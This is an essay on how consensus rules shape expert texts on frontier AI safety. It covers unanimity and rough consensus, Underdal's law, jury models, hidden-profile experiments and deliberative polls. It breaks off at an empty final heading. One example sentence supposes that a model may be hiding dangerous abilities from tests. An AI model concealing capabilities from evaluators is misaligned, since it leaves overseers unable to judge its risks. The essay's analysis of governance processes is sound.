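# What consensus-seeking deliberation can and cannot produce for frontier AI safety

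## What consensus means and how to tell whether a risk was dropped

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating a computer. Much of the guidance on keeping them safe comes from groups whose members try to agree on a text, including panels of scientists, standards committees, government delegations at summits, and drafting groups of academics and company staff. Two examples are the expert group behind the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI and the United Nations panel of scientists that reported in July 2026.

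These groups rarely have settled knowledge to draw on. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point to a lack of stable scientific consensus and note that most standards for managing AI risk were written when AI systems did one narrow job. Members therefore decide much of the content in discussion, and how they decide can affect which risks are included. The worry is that a group that must agree will tend to drop the risks its members dispute, those that would cost some members a lot to fix, and those with the worst outcomes. Whether this worry is right depends partly on what "agree" means, which varies more than one might expect.

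### One objection under three rules

*Unanimity* is the strictest rule. Every member must say yes, so one no blocks the decision. *Consensus* is less strict. A group has it when it reaches a decision without a vote and no member keeps up an objection, even if some dislike the result. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes states that join a consensus while holding specific reservations, which they then read into the record. *Rough consensus* is the working rule of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the group must answer every objection but does not have to satisfy the objector.

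Suppose a panel of twenty is drafting the sentence "Current tests cannot rule out that a model is hiding dangerous abilities", and one member thinks the evidence is too thin. Under unanimity, that member can block the sentence by declining to agree. Under consensus, the member has to object openly and keep objecting; the sentence passes if the member only has a reservation recorded in the minutes and then drops the matter. Under rough consensus, the chair asks exactly what is wrong with the evidence, and the sentence stays only if the other nineteen can give a good answer, whether or not it satisfies the objector. Without one, the sentence cannot go forward, even with nineteen members in favor.

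Resnick's idea of rough consensus is very different from majority rule. In one example, a hundred participants declare a network protocol ready, a few warn that it will cause congestion, and nobody replies to them. The group does not have rough consensus, because it has not answered the objection. If the objectors get tired and give up, they have only capitulated, and the group must still answer the objection. Under plain consensus, the group would have reached consensus once they stopped objecting.

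Real organizations use the word "consensus" loosely. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish joint technical standards, and the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC *Directives, Part 1* defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from "any important part of the concerned interests". Committee leaders decide whether an objector counts as an important part. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but the objector has no veto. Nottingham notes that EU law on standards uses the same formula. This definition is closer to rough consensus than to what diplomats mean by consensus. But in Resnick's account of rough consensus, the chair first considers the reason for an objection, whereas ISO/IEC leaders first consider who is making it. On paper, a lone expert with a good argument therefore has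 a better chance at the IETF, though ISO/IEC committees, too, must respond to every comment.

Diplomats usually treat one formal objection as enough to block consensus, but the president of the 2010 climate conference in Cancún declared consensus over Bolivia's express objection, as *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* (2013) recounts. A text can also be called a consensus without stating the rule behind it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes several rounds of feedback meant to bring out "points of broad consensus", but its account of the process gives no *inclusion threshold*, meaning the share of members who must support an item for it to be included. Judging a consensus text therefore requires knowing what the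 rule was and who applied it.

### Findings, priority lists and commitments

The value of agreement also depends on what the group is writing. For a *finding*, which states what is known, agreement matters as evidence, but it is not always good evidence. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the UN's climate panel, Hulme says agreement marks knowledge when the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence converge, and the people agreeing come from varied backgrounds. The evidence on frontier AI often falls short. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe solid data for some risks and a mixture of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for others. (The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had a leading part in both this report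 and the Singapore document.) When experts all accept the same sentence about a risk without solid data, they may agree on the facts or only on the wording.

A *commitment* is a promise or rule about conduct. Agreement matters in practice here because the people who agree are the ones who must act. UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for student simulations, warns that states which did not vote for a resolution are less likely to carry it out. According to the guide, the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus. A modest commitment that every large developer keeps may well do more good than a strong one that half of them ignore.

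A *priority list* ranks what matters, and the order depends on values as well as facts, so no experiment can show that research on cyberattacks should come before research on chatbots and mental health. Members can also reach agreement by adding items. Resnick describes a form of horse-trading in which two people stop objecting to each other's proposals and both proposals go in. Each addition only makes the list slightly longer, so a risk is more likely to end up buried among other items than struck out. Members can also agree more easily on a list than on a promise to delay a model, which would put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues argue that agreeing on research directions serves every party "at little to no competitive cost".

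### Contested, costly and high-stakes risks

A risk is *contested* if informed members of the group disagree about whether it is real or how likely it is. It is *costly* if its remedy would impose large costs on some members. It is *high-stakes* if the harm would be very large if it occurred, whatever its probability. Frontier AI risks often have all three properties. Capabilities change faster than researchers can collect evidence about them, so the newest and potentially gravest risks are also the least documented. And the verdict on such a risk can determine whether a company may deploy a system that cost billions of dollars.

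Contested, costly and high-stakes risks are still worth distinguishing because they affect a consensus text in different ways. A contested risk draws honest objections, which better evidence can settle. Better evidence helps less with a costly risk, because a member who would pay for the remedy has a reason to resist even a well-supported claim, and may well present that resistance as doubt about the data. With a high-stakes risk, the concern is about unlikely but severe outcomes in the tail of the distribution. A group that publishes only the estimate everyone accepts will publish something near the middle and leave those outcomes out.

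AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children shows that these properties don't always occur together. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues describe the science as comparatively mature and say the difficulty lies in standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. Few people dispute the harm. The remaining problem is partly technical and probably partly a question of who pays.

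A risk's severity is easy to confuse with how much experts disagree about it, even with good data. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, a survey in anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks, including "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. On average the panel gave this risk a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practice continued, where catastrophic means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That average makes the risk high-stakes, but it does not show whether the experts agreed. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the precision of the average, not how far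 apart the members' estimates were. A panel split evenly between 2% and 41% would have the same mean. The experts also judged who was responsible for each risk, but not what a remedy would cost those actors.

### Five ways to lose a risk

*Removal* is the simple case, where a sentence in a draft is missing from the final text. *Weaker wording* keeps the subject but makes the requirement weaker, as when "developers must" becomes "developers are encouraged to". A keyword search will miss that change, and a busy reader probably will too.

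*Exclusion from scope* can happen before writing begins, often for a respectable reason. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues cover only technical research and exclude research on AI policy. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, also by Bengio and colleagues, narrowed its subject to risks that arise at the frontier of capability. It notes in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and explains that other bodies, including the UN panel, consider those broader concerns. The narrowing kept uncertain and potentially severe risks and dropped more familiar ones, which is the reverse of what the worry about consensus would predict. This is weak evidence against the worry, though, because the writing team had full discretion over the content and did not need its reviewers to agree.

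People who have to produce a joint text may be tempted to narrow its scope to make agreement easier. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that a wide scope creates more opportunities for disagreement, while a narrow one may frustrate countries that care more about missing out on the technology's benefits.

*Demotion to a footnote*, or to an annex or separate statement, keeps a risk on record but outside the text that people reuse. Ebo and Prizeman describe how UN negotiators treat consensus text as "agreed language", which later meetings can copy without renegotiating it. A concern that one delegation records in a side document is unlikely to be copied this way.

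*Postponement* moves the risk to a later edition or meeting. For example, the ISO/IEC rules don't allow technical changes at the final vote on a standard, and the committee keeps members' comments for the next review.

### Did the process cause the loss?

It is easier to notice that a risk is missing than to show that the search for agreement removed it. The most direct test is to compare the final text with earlier drafts. Where drafts survive, a reader can date the change and sometimes trace it to a particular comment. ISO/IEC secretariats, for instance, must circulate a compilation of comments, with the action taken on each, when they move a committee draft forward. But organisers usually fix the scope before drafting starts, so the drafts may not show risks excluded at that stage. Drafts also don't show what participants never proposed because they knew who would object.

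Comparing the joint text with members' individual views can fill that gap. If most members privately rate a risk as grave but it barely appears in their joint text, the process may well be the reason. The Delphi study and the Singapore document can be used to test this method roughly. At least eight people, including Stephen Casper and Brian Tse, are listed as contributors to the Singapore document and also co-authored the Delphi study. Many of the study's co-authors served as its experts. The five risks the Delphi panel rated most severe include competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race and release unsafe systems, and the centralisation of power. The Singapore document sorts its research priorities into seven policy areas, and neither risk has a heading among them.

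The comparison cannot show whether consensus dropped these risks. The Delphi answers are anonymous, so no outsider can match the eight to their ratings, and the severity of a risk is different from the value of technical research on it. Racing between companies is largely a policy problem, and the Singapore organisers had ruled out policy at the start. If any risk was dropped, the decision about scope is a more likely cause than the rounds of feedback. Private views also need careful interpretation, because a single quick poll mixes two kinds of disagreement that Saeri and colleagues separate: genuine disagreement, and artificial disagreement, in which experts differ only because they have misunderstood a definition or not yet thought the matter through.

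The strongest evidence, when available, comes from comparison with a body that used a different rule on the same question. The Arms Trade Treaty is an unusually clear example. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text at a conference that required consensus, and the conference could not adopt it. Supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, where states could vote, and on 2 April it passed by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. The objection remained but could no longer block the treaty. Bodies that write about AI will seldom be so closely matched, because they tend to differ in membership, mandate and date as well as in rule, and any of these could explain a difference in what they publish.

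The main difficulty would remain even with perfect records, because a good process should drop poorly supported claims. If nineteen members show the twentieth that a sentence has no evidence behind it and the group cuts it, a comparison of drafts will still show a loss. Drafters can overstate risks as well as understate them. Pouget and colleagues mention that the Irish member of the advisory panel for the first, interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* published a dissent calling its general tone "excessively negative".

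Showing that a group systematically drops certain claims therefore requires comparing claims as well as texts, to see whether the group held claims that would cost its members money to the same standard of evidence as claims that would cost them nothing. If two claims have similar support and only the expensive one disappears, its cost is the more likely cause. It also helps to know what reason the drafters gave. Saeri and colleagues measured the risk to the welfare of AI systems but left it out of their main chart. They explain that their severity scale had no category for harm to an AI, and that several experts reported that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing. Readers can check this explanation even if they think it is a poor one.

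Thin evidence for a high-stakes risk is a reason not to assert that a catastrophe will happen, but it doesn't justify leaving the risk out, because the evidence usually supports a more modest claim. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report could include that statement without proof of the danger. If a group removes the strong claim without adding a more modest one, poor evidence does not fully explain the omission.

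## How a veto limits what a group can agree

The larger a group is, the harder it is to get every member to accept the same sentence. If each of *n* members independently accepts a sentence with probability *p*, it survives a unanimity rule with probability *pⁿ*. When each member is 95% likely to accept, a group of 30 keeps the sentence about 21% of the time. A group of 52, the size of the expert group behind the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, keeps it about 7% of the time.

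Most of that loss comes from requiring the last few members to agree. If the group of 30 kept any sentence with no more than three objectors, the same sentence would survive about 94% of the time. Under unanimity, a slightly more disputed sentence is also much less likely to survive. With 30 members, a sentence survives 74% of the time if each member is 99% likely to accept it, but only 4% of the time if each is 90% likely to.

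In real groups, a sentence is usually more likely to survive than this. Members who work for similar companies or have read the same papers tend to object to the same sentences, so objections concentrate on a few items. If the 30 members formed three blocs of ten, and each bloc always accepted or rejected a sentence together, the chance of survival would rise from 21% to 86%. Members also bargain. Someone who dislikes a sentence can accept it in return for a change elsewhere, or ask for a softer verb, which keeps the item in the text in a weaker form. The formula *pⁿ* cannot represent this weakening because it treats every item as either in or out.

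### The least enthusiastic member

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the law of the least ambitious program in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) quotes the law and sets out its conditions. If a group can act only when all the significant parties agree, and it considers a measure "only on its own merits", it can adopt only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal assumed that each party looks at its own gains and losses, and that without an agreement each party makes its own decisions.

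Suppose five AI developers are negotiating how many weeks of safety testing, *s*, to require before anyone releases a new model. Developer *i* gains *bᵢs* from the rule and loses *cᵢs*²/2 from the delay, for a net gain of *bᵢs* − *cᵢs*²/2. The loss grows faster than the gain because each extra week of delay hurts more than the last. The developer's favorite rule is *s* = *bᵢ*/*cᵢ*, but it will accept a stricter one up to *s* = 2*bᵢ*/*cᵢ*, where the loss equals the gain. Beyond that, it would rather have no rule.

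| Member | Favorite rule (weeks) | Strictest rule it accepts (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 16 |
| C | 6 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0.5 | 1 |

Under unanimity the group can require at most one week, because E would reject anything longer. If E can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the others will get only half a week. Under majority voting, six weeks would beat any other proposal, since three of the five members prefer it to anything shorter and three prefer it to anything longer. Adding a sixth member could lower the one-week limit but not raise it. An organiser who invites more parties to make a text more legitimate may therefore weaken it.

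The benefit *bᵢ* is how likely the member thinks the risk is to be real (its belief) times the harm each week of testing would prevent if it is (the severity). E's limit is therefore twice its belief times the severity, divided by its cost. If the harm were twice as large and nothing else changed, E would accept two weeks instead of one. In this model, then, a veto gives a group no reason to drop a risk just because it is severe. But a severe risk can still get little testing if a member doubts it is real or would find it expensive to address. If the harm were ten times as large but E thought the risk a hundred times less likely to be real, E's limit would fall to a tenth of a week.

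Severity may also help less than the formula implies, because E counts only the harm that matters to E. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, any further harm falls on other people and gives a purely self-interested company no reason to accept more testing.

The model fits commitments best. For a finding, *s* would have to stand for how strongly the group words its claim, and the cost would have to stand for any trouble the claim might cause a member. A priority list puts little burden on members, so nearly everyone's limit is high.

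### Ways past the limit

Underdal's law applies when members consider a measure only on its own merits. Negotiators often don't, because they can compensate reluctant members. If every member's *c* is 1 in the example and the group imposes six weeks of testing, A, B and C gain 42, 30 and 18, a total of 90, while D and E lose 6 and 15. A, B and C could give D and E the 21 they lost and still be 69 better off in total. For AI developers, the compensation might be help with testing costs or access to computing power. But E has good reason to exaggerate its losses. A scientific panel also has little to offer, and paying an expert to accept a finding would be corrupt.

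Members can also bundle several measures together. E might accept longer testing if the same agreement required its competitors to share information about security breaches. This can work well for commitments, because each member gives up something in return for something it wants more. It works badly for findings, because the horse-trading that Resnick describes can get two claims into a text without making either truer.

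The keener members can also threaten to go ahead alone. Underdal later added that a party has a real veto only if the measure cannot do without it. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took effect even though the United States had repudiated it. In the testing example, if the other four could adopt the rule without E, the limit would rise from one week to D's four. And if E would lose something by staying out, such as customers who trust only tested models, it might join a stricter agreement. A loss of 3 units would lead it to accept three weeks. But if the agreement does need a reluctant member like E, that member can threaten to walk out, or just wait until the others are short of time.

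In the 1980s, the UK was in a position like E's when the members of what became the EU negotiated limits on pollution from large combustion plants. According to Hovi and Sprinz, the decision required unanimity, and the UK wanted the weakest limits. The other governments compensated the UK's allies until it was isolated, and the UK then made concessions. So even a member with a formal veto may not want to use it alone. In negotiations on catalytic converters for small cars, however, a larger group of reluctant countries held out under unanimity, and the governments agreed on an ambitious policy only after the decision rule changed to majority voting.

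The order of proposals can also matter. Suppose one member wants a strict rule and another wants a mild one, but both prefer either rule to none. If they consider the strict rule first, the member who wants the mild one can safely veto it, because the other will then accept the mild rule rather than get nothing. If they consider the mild rule first, they end up with the strict one for the same reason. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the result, even though both members have a veto.

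Vetoes are still common despite these exceptions. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental agreements. The written rules call for unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but in practice the parties used one or the other in 79%, so many groups that are allowed to vote evidently prefer not to.

### A veto among people who want the same thing

Underdal's parties want different things, but a veto can also cause trouble among people who share a goal and have different information. The standard example is a jury that must reach a unanimous verdict. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) presents a model in which this rule protects innocent defendants much less than many people believe. They expect it to protect defendants because a single doubtful juror can prevent a conviction.

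In the model, each juror privately receives one piece of evidence that points to guilt or to innocence and is right more often than not. The jurors then vote without talking. Suppose one of twelve jurors has evidence that points to innocence. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, this juror's vote makes a difference only if the other eleven all vote guilty, because otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. If those eleven are voting according to their evidence, eleven pieces point to guilt and one to innocence. If each piece is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence were equally likely to begin with, guilt is about 4,800 times as likely as innocence. The juror should therefore ignore their own evidence and vote guilty. Economists call this the pivotal-voter argument, because jurors ask what must be true if their vote decides the case.

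The other jurors can reason this way too, and a guilty vote then reveals less about the evidence behind it. In the model's equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence sometimes vote guilty. With twelve jurors who think the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, they do so 82% of the time, and the jury convicts 21% of innocent defendants and acquits 48% of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict, jurors could follow their own evidence, and the jury would convict about 4% of innocent defendants and acquit about 12% of guilty ones. Making the jury larger does not solve the problem. Under the same assumptions, a unanimous jury of three convicts only 14% of innocent defendants. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* notes that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person does not approach zero as the jury grows.

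The size of the effect depends heavily on how sure the jurors must be before they would convict. If they must be at least 90% sure, the unanimous jury of twelve convicts about 0.5% of innocent defendants but acquits about 86% of guilty ones.

The same reasoning could affect an expert panel. Suppose twenty experts must all agree before they call a model dangerous, and one has test results suggesting that it's safe. If the other nineteen are ready to sign, the twentieth may infer that they have seen something worrying, and sign without mentioning the results. The panel may then raise a false alarm because nobody used the veto. The veto has the opposite effect in Underdal's account, where the most reluctant member uses it to weaken the text.

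### How much discussion helps

Jurors in real trials talk before they vote, and so do experts on panels. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added this step to the model as a straw poll, a nonbinding practice vote. If all the jurors would want the same verdict given the same evidence, they have no reason to mislead one another. They answer the straw poll honestly, everyone learns what the evidence shows overall, and the jury uses it equally well under any voting rule.

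Laboratory experiments broadly support this. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) summarises one that Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey published in 2000. Without communication, participants were reluctant to veto based on their own evidence, much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, and majority rule outperformed unanimity. When participants could hold a straw poll first, most of the difference between the rules disappeared. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015), participants voted strategically even though they were not told how reliable their evidence was. The basic tendency to vote strategically therefore doesn't seem to depend on knowing exact odds, which real panels rarely do.

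*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, in some groups with common interests and others with conflicting ones. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different outcomes. Discussion greatly reduced those differences and led to better decisions under every rule. Breitmoser and Valasek note that participants in these experiments were mostly truthful even when their interests conflicted, although theory predicted otherwise.

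The theory is still worth taking seriously, because participants in a laboratory have little at stake. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) shows why a veto could make dishonesty more attractive. Suppose some members of a three-person jury would convict if even one of the three pieces of evidence pointed to guilt, while others would want all three. A juror who is quick to convict has evidence of innocence and is deciding whether to lie about it in the straw poll. Under unanimity the lie is safe, because the juror can still block the conviction if the other answers persuade them that the defendant is innocent. Under majority rule the lie could lead the other two to convict someone the juror believes is innocent, and the juror couldn't stop them. That danger can keep jurors honest, provided they don't know one another's leanings.

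If the jurors do know one another's biases, the incentive to be honest disappears under majority rule as well. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that asking members to reveal their biases before a discussion can make them less truthful in it. This is a problem for the many expert panels that require members to declare their interests, though the declarations may still be worthwhile because they help readers judge the result. The argument also assumes that nobody can check what a member says. If members can show one another their evidence, unanimity can instead bring out more information than other rules, because anyone who wants a measure has to convince the most sceptical member. *Deliberation and Voting* (Odora) finds that no voting rule makes honest communication a stable outcome when there are enough voters and their interests partly conflict.

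Unanimity can also make members more honest when they care about how they personally voted. Breitmoser and Valasek mention experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration and may want to avoid blame for approving a drug that turns out to have severe side effects. Under majority rule, such an expert can encourage colleagues to approve a useful drug while voting against it, but this would fail under unanimity because approval needs every vote. In their experiment, 20% to 26% of participants followed a strategy of this kind under majority rule, and practically none did under unanimity. The groups that needed unanimity also made the best decision more often. Members of an AI safety panel could face the same temptation if they thought a warning was justified but would rather not sign it.

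A veto can also improve a discussion by making it longer. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues) models a committee that can keep collecting information until enough members agree to stop. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to slower but more accurate decisions, while a simple majority is more vulnerable to impatient members. The extra accuracy may not be worth the wait when the subject changes as quickly as frontier AI does.

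Discussion therefore reduces the effect of the voting rule most when members want the same outcome and can share what they know. A panel on frontier AI may meet neither condition, because some members may work for companies that would pay for the remedy and may hold test results they are not allowed to disclose. In the testing example, discussion can help if E accepts only one week because it doubts the risk, since good evidence could change its mind. Discussion will help much less if E already believes in the risk but can't afford the delay.

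### What happens if the group fails to agree

Who benefits from a veto depends on the *default*, which is what happens if the group fails to agree. In Underdal's account, the default is that each party goes its own way. But in many organisations, an existing rule stays in force until the members agree to change it. Hovi and Sprinz point out that a veto then protects members who want to keep the rule. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the economic sanctions on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Once the sanctions were in force, any permanent member could keep them by vetoing their removal.

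Rules short of unanimity can work the same way. The international convention on trade in endangered species requires a two-thirds majority to ban trade in a species completely and another to lift the ban, so just over a third of the countries voting can keep a ban in place. In 1996 and 1997, a group of EU governments led by the UK tried to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice but failed because changing the treaties required unanimity.

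This kind of protection would preserve outdated safety rules as well as strong ones. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, whom Hovi and Sprinz discuss, observed that existing policies tend to become less suitable as circumstances change, but under unanimity a single member who still prefers them can block any reform. A testing requirement written for one generation of AI models could remain unchanged long after its tests had stopped detecting the dangers of newer models.

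When a panel is writing a finding, the wording of the question can set the default. Suppose ten experts assess a model, and each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. If all ten must agree before the panel calls the model dangerous, a false alarm is almost impossible, but the panel will fail to identify a dangerous model 65% of the time. If all ten must agree before the panel calls the model safe, it will almost never clear a dangerous one, but it will fail to clear a safe model 65% of the time. The experts and their evidence are the same in both cases. (Real panels get less protection than this, because experts often share blind spots, and because some may go along with the others as the jurors do in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model.)

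Criminal courts favour the defendant by default, following the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The law regards a wrongful acquittal as the lesser mistake. For a severe AI risk, missing a real danger may be a worse mistake than raising a false alarm. If it were 99 times as bad, a panel that wanted to minimise expected harm should give a warning whenever the chance of danger was above 1%. A rule that allows a warning only when every member is convinced of the danger requires far more certainty than that.

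When a panel leaves a risk out of its report, AI development normally continues as before. Requiring unanimity about what to include therefore lets the least worried member decide. The developers that added safeguards in 2025 used the opposite default, acting because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Some institutions have reversed the default in their formal rules. At the World Trade Organization, for example, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it.

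Requiring everyone to agree that a model is safe also causes serious problems. One stubborn or self-interested member could keep a useful and harmless system off the market indefinitely. Tests can seldom prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so an objector could nearly always cite some remaining doubt. A panel could instead ask both whether the model is safe and whether it is dangerous, and report when it agrees on neither. The ten experts above would fail to agree on either about 65% of the time, whether the model was actually safe or dangerous. Someone would still have to decide whether the developer could release the model in the meantime.

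## What discussion does to minority information and minority views

In the jury experiments, each juror held one piece of evidence and could report it in a word. Members of an expert panel each know many things, and much of what they know overlaps. Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that groups usually make little use of facts that only one or two members know, even when nobody has a reason to hide anything.

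### Facts that only a few members know

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, and Candidate A had the most good ones. Some groups of four received the complete profiles. In other groups, each member's profiles left out most of A's strengths and most of B's weaknesses, although the four members together had all the facts. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, because members can see which option is best only if they pool their facts.

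| Candidate | Good facts in full profile | Good facts each member saw | Bad facts in full profile | Bad facts each member saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2, different for each member | 4 | 4, the same for all |
| B | 4 | 4, the same for all | 4 | 1, different for each member |
| C | 4 | 1, different for each member | 4 | 1, different for each member |

The students read their sheets, privately noted a preference, gave the sheets back and then talked until they had chosen someone. The researchers had warned them that other members might have different information. If each student had mentioned two good facts about A, the group would have known all eight.

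When members had complete profiles, 83% of groups chose A, compared with only 18% when the information was divided. In the version shown in the table, discussion raised the share of members who wrongly preferred B from 61% to 75%. Memory tests before and after the discussion suggest that this happened because members remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, which most of them had already read, but no more of its faults.

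Stasser and Titus give two reasons: people tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that many members know has more chances to come up. If each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability *m*, and *k* members know it, the group hears it with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)*ᵏ*. In a 1989 experiment by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna, groups discussed about 18% of the facts that only one member held. At that rate, a panel of twenty would have a 98% chance of hearing a fact that all its members know and a 33% chance of hearing one that only two know.

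Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles from 25 years of research. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises the pooled results. The share of unique facts that a group mentioned correlated with the quality of its decision at 0.56, a large effect by the standards of psychology. The share of discussion spent on unique facts correlated with decision quality at only 0.25, so mentioning the facts seems to matter more than discussing them at length.

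Suppose two members of a panel of twenty know about a dangerous ability in a new AI model, perhaps because they ran the tests. The 33% figure is surely too low for them, since people remember a danger to human life more easily than a candidate's view on dormitory visiting hours. If each had a 70% chance of raising it, the panel would hear about it 91% of the time. But the other eighteen would still have to take it seriously. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 25 groups began with three members supporting one candidate and one supporting another, and the lone member's candidate never won. The seven groups that chose A despite divided information each happened to start with at least two supporters of A, half the group. Two members in twenty are in a much weaker position. A veto would let them block a statement that the model is safe, but it would not let them add a warning.

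Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if members shared every fact, because people judge new facts by how well they fit an existing preference. The order of discussion therefore matters. In one experiment they describe, 40% of groups found the best option when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences. A panel discussing a risk would do better to share facts before asking for everyone's position.

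The most direct evidence about consensus comes from an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), also in that review. Groups that had learned to value independent and critical thinking did better on a hidden profile than groups that had learned to value consensus. So valuing consensus can worsen a group's decisions even when no formal rule requires agreement. Groups also did better when members knew who was informed about what, and when one member sincerely disagreed from the start. Assigning someone to disagree, as in devil's advocacy, has had more mixed results.

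### When everyone already leans the same way

Discussion can also change how strongly people hold a view. In *group polarisation*, members who lean one way before a discussion lean further that way after it. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* with 63 citizens of Colorado, some from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. They recorded their opinions privately before and after trying to reach a group position on each issue.

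The Boulder participants became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs participants became more conservative. Views within each group also grew more alike. The final answers were private, so people had apparently changed their minds and not just agreed out of politeness.

Polarisation is sometimes justified. Stasser and Titus work through a case in which three people all know the four arguments for one option and the same four of the seven arguments for another. Each also knows a different one of the remaining three. Everyone starts with a five-to-four balance in favor of the second option, and after a full exchange the balance is seven to four. If the arguments are equally good, the group is right to become more confident. But confidence also grows without new evidence when people seek approval and avoid disagreement. A reader who sees only the final text can't tell which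 happened.

For a panel on AI risk, the direction of the shift depends on the members' initial views. A panel made up mostly of sceptics may become more certain that a catastrophe is unlikely, and a panel of worried researchers may become more worried. Polarisation is therefore a good reason to ask how the organisers chose the members, but it gives little reason to expect that groups will generally drop severe risks.

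### Deliberative polls

The most hopeful evidence about discussion comes from *deliberative polling*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters, selected at random to represent the country, spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They received briefing materials checked by experts with opposing views, met in randomly assigned, moderated groups of about 13, and put questions to panels of experts who disagreed. Nobody asked them to reach agreement. They filled in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the weekend, as did a control group of 844 people who stayed at home.

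Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals. They moved closer together on 22 of these, and Stanford News (2021) reports that the movement was significant on 19. For example, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups, covering 2,601 combinations of group and issue. If social pressure had driven the discussions, members' views should have become more alike and more extreme in most groups. They became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but on average by very little, and more extreme in only 45.4%. Groups did not usually move towards the opinions of their male, better-educated or richer members. Participants did change their opinions, by about a fifth of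 the scale on average.

Fishkin is an author of both studies, so independent replications would be welcome. Differences in design probably explain much of the sharp contrast with Colorado. The Colorado groups were like-minded and tried to reach a joint position. The polls mixed people at random, gave everyone the same balanced information and let them answer in private. Luskin and colleagues argue that a group told to find consensus will tend to become more alike simply by following that instruction. They also think that public votes and shows of hands push people towards whichever side is ahead. On their account, deliberative polls do well partly because they do not seek consensus, which makes them weak evidence for panels that do.

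The polls also avoid the hidden-profile problem more than they solve it. A good briefing gives everyone the important facts, so far fewer depend on one member speaking up. Frontier AI panels could copy this by circulating test results before the first meeting. But whoever writes the briefing then has a lot of power, and may not have heard of a danger that only two people know about.

### When a veto helps people to be heard

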